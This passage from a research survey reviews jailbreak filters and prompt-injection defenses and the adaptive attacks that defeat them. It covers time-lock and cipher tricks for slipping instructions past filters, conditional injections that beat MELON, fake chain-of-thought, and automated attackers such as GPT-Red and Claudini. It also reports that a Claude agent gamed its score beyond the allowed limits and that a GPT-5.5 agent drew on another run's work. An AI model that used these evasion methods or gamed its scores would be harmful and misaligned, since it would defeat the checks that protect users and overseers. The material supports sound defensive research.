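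How much refusals fell also depends on the comparison. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third in the table, which includes a first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested themselves.

None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak of the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also got past GPT-5's input filter without starting from a human-written jailbreak. It learns only from whether the filter flags each attempt, so keeping the filter's design and scores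 secret doesn't stop it.

### Why a weaker filter must miss something

A developer wants a filter to be much cheaper than the model it protects, because it has to check every conversation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be enough to defeat any prompt filter. Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. One design hides the key, s, in this calculation:

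$$s = x^{2^{t}} \bmod N$$

N is the product of two large primes, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. To find s, a computer starts with x and squares it t times, taking the remainder at each step. The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to compute s quickly. Cryptographers believe nobody else can find s much faster than by doing all t squarings in order. An attacker can therefore choose t so that the model has time to open the message but the filter doesn't.

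A filter could still block anything that looks like a puzzle. To prevent this, Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the random choices that a language model makes when it writes text, so the resulting prompt looks ordinary. The protected model recovers those choices from the text, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as secure as cryptographers think, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

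Ball and colleagues prove that some models are impossible to protect with a fast prompt filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes beyond the theorem by presenting this as a limit on every system of this kind. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular commercial model would recover and obey a message hidden this way. But they say that attacks that look artificial in theory have often turned up in practice, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency.

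An October 2025 experiment described in Quanta Magazine shows the gap between filters and models more directly. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid requests with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The models behind Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode it, but their filters could not.

A filter that reads the answer has an advantage here, because by then the model has solved the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for such filters, but it applies when harm is hard to recognize even in plain text, as it might be in a complicated business plan. A probe also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because it uses the model's internal activity, but it may still miss some attacks.

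### Monitoring and bans

Like Cohen's proof about viruses, the theorem shows that some attacks will get through but not how much work an attacker must do to find one. A company that runs its own model can make the search harder. Anthropic's post on the challenge suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the filters, and updating the filters if those users have found a weakness.

Suppose a company closes an account after five blocked attempts. At a success rate of 3.3% per try, an attacker has about a 16% chance of getting through before each account is closed, and so would need about six accounts on average. At 0.2%, the attacker would need nearly 100. The attack that Davies and colleagues describe should be especially visible, because the attacker has to keep testing what the filter will flag.

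Bans punish some innocent users, and would punish many if a single block were enough to close an account. They also do little to stop someone who copies a published jailbreak that works the first time, or who practices on a model running on their own computer.

A successful attack doesn't set off the filter, so the developer needs another way to find it. Anthropic's safeguards report describes stronger classifiers that review conversations afterwards and can use more computation than a real-time filter because they don't have to keep up with a live answer. Anthropic also pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Before release, Anthropic had US and UK government testers attack several versions of the filters, and used their findings to strengthen the filters.

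Each of these sources can supply examples for the next round of training. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their filters only on attacks by people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data, which implies that other testers' attempts were. In 2026 Anthropic opened a similar program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. That June, it built a classifier for the same model to block a single reported jailbreak.

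All of this depends on the company running its filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that it had not run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

Rapid response also can't take back an answer the model has already given. Peng and colleagues consider it a poor sole defense when a single answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, it forecast in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If the forecast is right, someone who relies on public jailbreaks for a months-long project would lose access repeatedly, though someone who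 needs only an afternoon's help could wait for a day when one works.

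## Prompt injection: defenses trained and tested on known attacks

Closing accounts can slow down people who write jailbreaks, but it does little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. The attacker only has to leave text where somebody's AI agent will read it. Refusing the task doesn't solve the problem either, because a user still wants an email summarized even if it contains an injected instruction. A good defense ignores the instruction and completes the task.

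The first published defense, Riley Goodside's quotation marks, worked until Brian Mastenbrook got past it by imitating a finished translation. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described how instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material could take over real applications. As developers gave models tools for sending email and moving money, researchers built several kinds of defense based on the injections they had seen.

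### Reminders and repeated requests

The earliest defenses were short additions to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues recall that developers wrote "browsing: disable" and attackers countered with "browsing: enable". *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) cites 2023 guides from the website Learn Prompting for stronger versions. One version warns the model that outside text may try to mislead it. Another encloses that text between random characters so that an attacker can't imitate the closing mark.

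A third defense, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in March 2024, marks the outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's.

These defenses require few resources and work with any model. But they are instructions, so they help only if the model follows them over the attacker's instructions.

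### StruQ and SecAlign

A developer can instead train the model to treat outside text as data. In *StruQ* (2024), the first of three such defenses from teams led by Sizhe Chen, a program separates the instructions from the data with reserved markers before passing both to the model. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. *StruQ* reports that the trained models were secure against many kinds of handwritten injection. They were also more resistant than before to injections found by a search program, but not secure against them.

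*SecAlign* (2024) also trains the model on wrong answers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, illustrate the method with a request for a recipe. The data contains the name of the dish, "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is a recipe and the rejected answer is about yoga. Training lowers this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log R_{\text{recipe}} - \log R_{\text{yoga}})\bigr)$$

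Each R measures how training has changed the probability of an answer to the input with the injection. It is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely than it was originally and the yoga answer becomes less likely.

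In 90% of the training examples, SecAlign adds only the stray instruction to the data. In the other 10%, it first adds a fake answer, as if the model had already finished its task. Adding a fake answer is essentially Mastenbrook's trick from 2022, so the training set reuses a specific published technique as well as the general idea of injection.

SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction wherever it came from. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request. One defended model returned an empty reply to a user who had asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

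Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles email, banking, travel and chat, and some of the material it reads contains injections. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of the ordinary tasks without a defense and 6.2% with SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and used the model's own answers for training. The resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. Some of the gain in completed tasks came from fixing an unrelated problem, the original model's tendency to get stuck in loops.

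### Detectors and hidden signals

Detectors, such as Google's proprietary Model Armor, screen outside text before the main model acts on it. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two detectors, Protect AI's and Meta's PromptGuard, had come to rely on certain words. They flagged a harmless sentence because it contained "ignore", a common word in injections. *InjecGuard* also introduced a detector, now called PIGuard, to reduce such false alarms.

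Two other defenses use a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel gives a separate model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel flags the text, because the model has probably followed an instruction in it instead. DataSentinel also trains this model against attacks designed to fool it.

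MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize whatever the agent's tools returned. A summary shouldn't require sending an email, for example, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from the text the tools returned.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Researchers had reason to doubt the low attack success rates reported for these defenses. In March 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues got past all eight injection defenses they tested. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites this result as one reason to tune attacks to each defense. That October, Nasr and colleagues released a larger test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which later appeared at the USENIX Security conference.

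The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Two members knew the defenses well. Chawin Sitawarin had helped create StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had written Learn Prompting's guide to sandwiching.

They tested ten defenses against prompt injection: Spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, the four detectors, DataSentinel and MELON. The other two were jailbreak defenses, namely circuit breakers and RPO, which uses a gradient search to write a protective prompt. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defense. All four kinds of attack repeat the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the promising ones and using the results to make better proposals:

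- **Gradient search.** The team used GCG, the suffix search from 2023, but only against RPO, because it considers gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model without safety training received the methods section of the defense's own paper. It then had five rounds to improve an injection or jailbreak, seeing the target's response and a score after each one. The team ran 32 such sessions per example and trained the attacking model on the results.
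- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier injections, a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

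The table shows results for the seven defenses the team added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack was a single well-known AgentDojo template, and the evolutionary search ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
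| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard blocked every attempt of the fixed attack but failed against most of the adaptive ones. PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The other five defenses did no better. Three months after Meta-SecAlign's release, evolutionary search raised the attack success rate against it from a reported figure of about 2% to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and circuit breakers, though the developers of circuit breakers had measured an average success rate of 3.8% in their own tests. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases and gradient search in 96%.

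DataSentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. The team's attacks got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

Human participants did even better as a group: on the 29 scenarios that both they and the evolutionary search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

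The contest's success rates per submission are less informative. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had. Each of these comparisons also used only one scenario.

### Why the fixed tests looked so good

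A fixed test can reveal little about whether a defense is effective. When GPT-5 Mini had no added defense, the AgentDojo template never worked on it, but evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added a useless defense and tested it with the template would have measured an attack success rate of 0%.

Known attacks are a narrow sample of possible attacks, and developers often test their defenses on examples similar to the ones they built them around. Attackers look for unfamiliar cases, so a defense that handles only familiar ones is less useful than a similarly limited model would be in most areas of machine learning. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

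The successful attacks adapted old ideas to each defense. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, so the attackers presented the malicious action as a step needed to complete that request. Against the trained models, they usually imitated messages from the system's operator. Detectors look for text that tries to override the user, so the attackers disguised their instructions as routine office procedures.

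They beat DataSentinel by redefining the task. They beat MELON with an injection that told the agent to carry out the malicious action unless its task was to write a summary, so the action appeared only in MELON's first run. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to a shared design, in which the defenses check whether outside text looks or behaves like a known injection. It argues that they should instead check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, because an attacker can rewrite the text in countless ways but can't change the request.

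The researchers retested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The defenses' worst results averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks covered only 40, which the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable.

One remedy is to train on machine-generated adaptive attacks, but these can also lack variety. When He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate extra training attacks, the attacking model found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. The retrained defense resisted those templates better, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their defense, RETA, rewards the attacking model for variety and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. They report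 that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time.

### Was the test fair?

Some of the conditions favored the attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much work it would take. By their standard, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in a day isn't secure. But a company deciding whether to buy a defense does care how much work it adds for an attacker.

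Most of these defenses added little work for the attacker. On the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries. With the seven defenses, the medians ranged from 14 to 46. Meta-SecAlign's training raised the median from 14 to 37. These figures leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the total effort, but few attackers would stop because they needed another 30 queries.

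An attacker's limited budget matters more against a strong model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports attacks on GPT-5 with TAP, a rewording attack, in runs that averaged between half an hour and two and a half hours. Fewer than 5% of the attempts worked. But injections that TAP designed to work across many tasks succeeded at least once in four runs on 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal. This matters because an attacker who can choose among many victims may need only one success.

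The evolutionary search also received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which an attacker who plants text in an email would rarely see. The contest participants succeeded without such scores, but they could watch the agent work, which most real attackers can't do with a victim's agent. Those attackers would have to practice on their own account with the same product and hope that the injection also worked on other people's accounts.

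A company would also normally combine defenses, but the study mostly tested them one at a time. It did test Meta-SecAlign with a second defense added. Evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign alone, 84% with MELON added, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard made almost no difference. PIGuard helped the most, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%.

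So a second layer can help, but none of these pairs came close to stopping the search. Nasr and colleagues state that their attacks also got past combinations of several guardrails, but they give detailed figures only for pairs. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

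The paper concedes that detectors can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". In the table, PIGuard and MELON stopped the copied template completely, but PromptGuard and Model Armor reduced its success only from 30% to 26% and 28%, respectively. One template can't represent all copied attacks, but a company that buys a detector to stop them should check that it does.

### Replies and retests in 2026

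In a later version of their paper, Meta-SecAlign's developers cite the attack, acknowledge that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and conclude that prompt injection isn't solved. In their own test, GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B model and 98.1% of the time against the undefended one. Sizhe Chen and others have since proposed a successor based on adversarial training.

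Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) confirmed the weakness with much less information about the target. In *PISmith*, they trained a small attacking model that could send text to the defended model and read its replies, but could not see its internals or any detector scores. At first almost every attempt failed, and the attacking model tended to fixate on the few that worked, so they kept it exploring and gave extra weight to its rare successes.

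Two kinds of fixed attack succeeded an average of 4% and 7% of the time against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign across 13 tests. The trained attacker averaged 87% per attempt and succeeded almost every time when given ten attempts. It had learned from only 100 examples, all from one of the 13 tests. Yin and colleagues also tested sandwiching, PIGuard, PromptGuard, DataSentinel and three other defenses on Qwen3-4B. Each of the seven failed to withstand the attacker, made the model less useful, or did both.

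GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, was harder to attack. On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in 24% of attempts, while the fixed attacks succeeded in at most 2%. More varied training examples raised the attacker's success rate to 52%.

Some developers now include adaptive attacks in their own tests. *MINE* (2026) introduces a defense that removes suspicious passages, and tests it with an attack designed with full knowledge of the defense. The attack hides two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of the text. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against a simple reminder and 80% against a warning instruction.

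MELON had a low attack success rate in this test only because it discarded the document along with the injection, so the model answered just 9.8% of the questions correctly. Sandwiching did fairly well on shorter documents, where the attack succeeded 16% of the time, but this attack wasn't designed to beat sandwiching.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from the models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check looks promising for protecting a known password but less useful for an agent that sends email, because a program can't detect a harmful message as easily as a particular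 string.

By late 2026, the leading models resisted most of the older attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Injections that succeeded in a large public contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when the researchers used a group of cooperating AI agents as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon followed the injection in 34 of 100 scenarios, and three leading open models each did so in 99.

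These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. The injected goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model that would have refused a plainly malicious instruction might still have followed these. The researchers had also turned off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. Even so, 34 failures in 100 is far above the near-zero rate that the older tests suggest.

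The DeepMind team couldn't rerun most of the earlier adaptive attacks on the new models because researchers had withheld the code or the attacking models for fear of misuse. The team describes Prompt Siren, from Meta's researchers, as the only reproducible public option, although Yin and colleagues have also released their code. Prompt Siren's attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside protections on. A version of the DeepMind attack succeeded in 6, using at most 25 queries each, so a developer who relied on Prompt Siren alone would have missed at least four weaknesses.

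## Automated attackers, and designs that do not rely on known attacks

A developer who tests only with public attacks has to wait for someone to publish the next one, and some researchers withhold their best attacks. Google and OpenAI avoid the wait by running programs that keep producing new prompt injections, then training their models on the results. Other researchers have tried to limit what an injected instruction can do even when a model follows it, so that the wording of the next attack matters less.

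### Training Gemini on generated attacks

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how the company used these attacks to train Gemini 2.5. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email that contains an injection. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send it to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know this information or the rest of the conversation, so the same injection has to work in many conversations.

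Three search programs wrote the injections. TAP and Actor Critic write plain language, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens. In every setting, at least one of the three succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

To make training data, Google ran the programs on a wide range of invented conversations and used the successful injections to generate thousands more. To get a correct response for each one, Google ran the model again with a warning not to reveal private information and kept the replies in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

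The training covered attacks on the email tool but not the calendar tool, so that Google could check whether the protection carried over. Google then ran all three programs from scratch against the new model. The table shows how often each program's best injection stole a passport number.

| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
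| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 resisted nearly all the random-looking injections, even with the calendar tool, but plain-language injections still worked about half the time or more in three of four cases. R2D2 had shown a similar pattern, but its training used only suffixes, whereas Google's had included plain-language attacks. Google suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater ability helped the plain-language attacks, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow injected ones better.

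Google had also tried 1,799 saved prompts that it had tuned against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, even though the prompts involved tools absent from the training. Google admits that it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had stopped testing there.

In one of the hardest cases, TAP with the calendar tool, a simple warning in the prompt did more than the training. Gemini 2.0 with the warning failed 10.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 failed 94.6% of the time without it and 6.2% with it. But the warning forbids the model to reveal private information, even when users want it to, and Google thinks the warning may work less well against attacks that take several steps.

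Google reports that the training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, so it is worth doing even if the protection is partial. It is hard to know how much protection it gives, because the same three programs supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. Google calls the protection against other kinds of attack "unquantifiable".

### OpenAI's attacking models

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages and act on them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker could test draft injections in a simulator, which returned the reasoning and actions the browser agent would have produced. Outsiders can't see that reasoning in full, so OpenAI hoped its attacker would find weaknesses first.

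In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on newly discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining. The same process could include techniques that OpenAI sees outsiders using, which would directly reuse real attacks.

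OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a more general attacker and reports numerical results. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. The defenders therefore couldn't do well by refusing everything. As they improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, which pushed GPT-Red toward new ones. He et al. had found that an attacking model without this pressure settled on two templates.

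The training took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and OpenAI does not share the finished attacker. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite, with human participants as a group doing better than the search program. However, OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of attempts each side had.

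GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.3, and GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, and OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability.

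OpenAI measured the 0.05% rate using the same attacker that supplied the training data. The image classifier trained on the fast gradient sign method also did very well against that method, but failed completely against PGD. Such a complete failure is less likely here because GPT-Red's attacks are much more varied and OpenAI measured the rate in settings it had held back from training, though only testing with a different attacker could rule it out.

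The figure also covers only direct injections, which usually come from the user. For instructions planted in web pages and developer tools, OpenAI reports that its latest models resist over 97% of attacks on several tests, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

### Coding agents that improve attacks

The same kind of automation can work for attackers. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents the code and results of 33 published attack methods, including GCG, and a fixed computing budget. Each agent wrote a new program to search for jailbreaks, ran it, checked its score and tried again, for about a hundred rounds. The programs need full access to the target model's files.

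One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open filter from OpenAI that checks messages against a written policy. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5% of these past the filter, while Claude's best programs from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past. An attacker would still have to get the model behind the filter to answer.

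For the other target, Meta-SecAlign, the agents developed their programs by trying to make three unrelated models output random tokens. The best programs then forced the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded in 82% even after automatic tuning. Forcing one word is easier than making an agent carry out a malicious task, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. But it shows that a program can break a defended model that it wasn't developed for.

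The researchers also tested how much the agents relied on published work by giving some of them only GCG. The table shows the lowest loss each agent's programs reached on the random-token task (lower is better).

| Agent | Given only GCG | Given all 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The library clearly helped, but these figures are losses on the training targets, not attack success rates, so they don't show how much of the 80% or the 100% depended on the library. The agents without the library still had internet access, so the test compared agents that were given the literature with agents that had to look for it. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

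Even starting from only GCG, Opus 4.6 got below 3.78, the strongest published method's result with default settings, but not below 1.70, that method's result after tuning. With the full library, most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting parts of existing methods, and new ideas were rare. Published attack code can therefore help attackers even after a defense has stopped the original attack, because an agent can reuse parts of the code.

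Defenders can run the same agents, and *Claudini* argues that every new defense should have to withstand their attacks. But the agents need supervision. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 began raising its score by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random starting points, which didn't help on new requests. A GPT-5.5 agent found a Claude run on the same processors and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the GPT-5.5 agent and rolled it back to an earlier point.

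### How models judge who is speaking

Whether training on attacks can ever catch up with new ones depends on what the model learns. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two possibilities. A model might notice that a text came from a web page and ignore any instruction in it, however phrased, in which case it could resist attacks it had never seen. Or it might rely on recognizing typical attacks, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, which would leave it vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

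The software around a model tags each piece of text with its role, such as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. To test whether models rely on these tags, Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the target model's style and put it in a user's message or a web page. The fake reasoning should carry no authority, because the tags mark it as coming from outside the model.

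Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With fake reasoning, the three older or open models complied more than 80% of the time and the GPT-5 models 17–52% of the time. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as sensible ones. But rewording the fake reasoning to keep its argument and remove the model's characteristic style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

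They also studied the internal activity of four open models. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. In real conversations, when they put text written like a user's message inside the tags for tool output, the classifier still gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injection succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier gave the command the lowest probability of being the user's, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest.

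Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognizing known patterns, so developers will have to keep adding new ones. They expect this to cause problems eventually, because a model that learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, but cannot tell where the text came from, must also distrust its own reasoning.

The experiments are good evidence that style can override the tags, but weaker evidence that training can't change this. GPT-Red's Fake Chain-of-Thought appears to be much the same attack, and OpenAI reduced its success rate tenfold without reporting the side effects that Ye and colleagues predict. OpenAI credits its own attacker with the discovery, so this isn't a documented case of reuse. Gemini's training also gave some protection when the model used a tool that the training hadn't covered. Neither result shows whether the models now track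 the source of a text or have only learned a broader set of patterns. Running the same kind of classifier on a model before and after such training could help settle this.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

A developer can also design an agent so that its safety doesn't depend on a model telling instructions from data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the best-known design of this kind, from Google DeepMind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

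1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, starts running the program and fetches the email.
3. The program passes the email to a second model, which is quarantined. It has no tools, and can only return a value in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
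4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow reminders to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the email, and the program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can at most return the stranger's address in place of Bob's. In the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, the reminder would then have gone to the stranger, but CaMeL's tags and policies prevent this.

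*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can't take any action outside it. Outside data can affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how an injection is worded, so a newly published phrasing doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't ensure that the data is true, and an injection can still corrupt a summary the user asked for.

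Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted 144 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking tests to show how much of the protection comes from the plan alone. In 97, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan should stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained an action the attacker could misuse, such as a payment, and only a policy could reliably prevent that.

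Without policies, one of the easy cases was still unsafe. The task was to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore use every tool.

### What the guarantee costs

When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, its policies substantially reduced the number of tasks it completed. Without the policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with another. With them, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. These percentages are rough because the researchers ran only 16 tasks, three times each. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had earlier described CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of other agents.

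*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the defense the paper introduces. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

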